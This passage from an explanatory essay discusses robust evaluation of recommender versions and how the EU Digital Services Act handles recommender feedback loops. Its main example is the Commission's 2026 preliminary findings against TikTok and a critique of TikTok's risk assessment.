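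El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that fooling every evaluator is harder than fooling one. A company could apply this by using the lowest score instead of the median, which would be −9 in the example, but it would then reject many good versions because a single measure happened to underrate them. They also suggest testing candidates on one measure chosen at random, which takes less computation than using them all. But if the optimiser maximises its expected score, the effect is similar to averaging, and the heavy tail presumably remains. They offer these ideas as directions for research and have not tested them on a recommender.

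### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess systemic risks, including risks to mental health and to minors, at least once a year, and must consider how their recommender systems influence those risks. They must also assess the risks before introducing any function likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which may include testing and adapting their recommender systems.

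Article 38 requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. This version cannot use a person's clicks to choose their recommendations, which breaks the loop between the two. But the law doesn't make it the default, and Cunningham and colleagues found that people often make little use of controls over ranking. A list of the most popular videos also satisfies the requirement, and the Music Lab experiments showed that such lists can produce a popularity loop.

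On 6 February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these duties, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the law because features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations could encourage compulsive use. According to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026), the Commission found that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls took effort and technical knowledge to set up. It suggested disabling infinite scroll gradually, adding breaks at night and changing the recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson calling the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

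Preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July, and the Commission issued another set on 6 November, this time about a feedback loop. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers that TikTok neither assessed this "rabbit hole" effect properly nor did enough to reduce it. TikTok disputes this too, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

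These findings are not final. TikTok can respond to them, and a decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A decision may take a while. Jacobs notes in *Europe is coming after infinite scroll* that more than a year passed between the initial findings against X and a formal ruling. Meta was under a parallel investigation at the time of the February announcement.

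TikTok's risk assessment shows how a platform can report on a feedback loop without measuring it. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examines the company's 2025 report, in which TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure to permitted videos can harm wellbeing. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that avoid recommending too many similar videos in a row on sensitive themes, but the company doesn't state in the report how much repetition these models allow. It rates the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules. But as Isola points out, the safeguard applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the removals provide no evidence about whether it works.

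No article of the DSA explicitly requires an experiment to detect effects that appear only after deployment. The annual assessment covers the service as it runs, including harm that has already happened, so a platform can't ignore such effects just because its tests before launch missed them. Isola argues that meeting the duty to take effective measures depends on outcomes, which for rabbit holes means whether users get fewer and shorter runs of harmful recommendations. A platform would struggle to show this without a comparison group. But the law sets no minimum length for a test, requires no holdout group and does not specify what to measure. A platform has to assess a change before launch only if it expects a critical effect, and the conjecture concerns versions whose test results give no reason to expect one.
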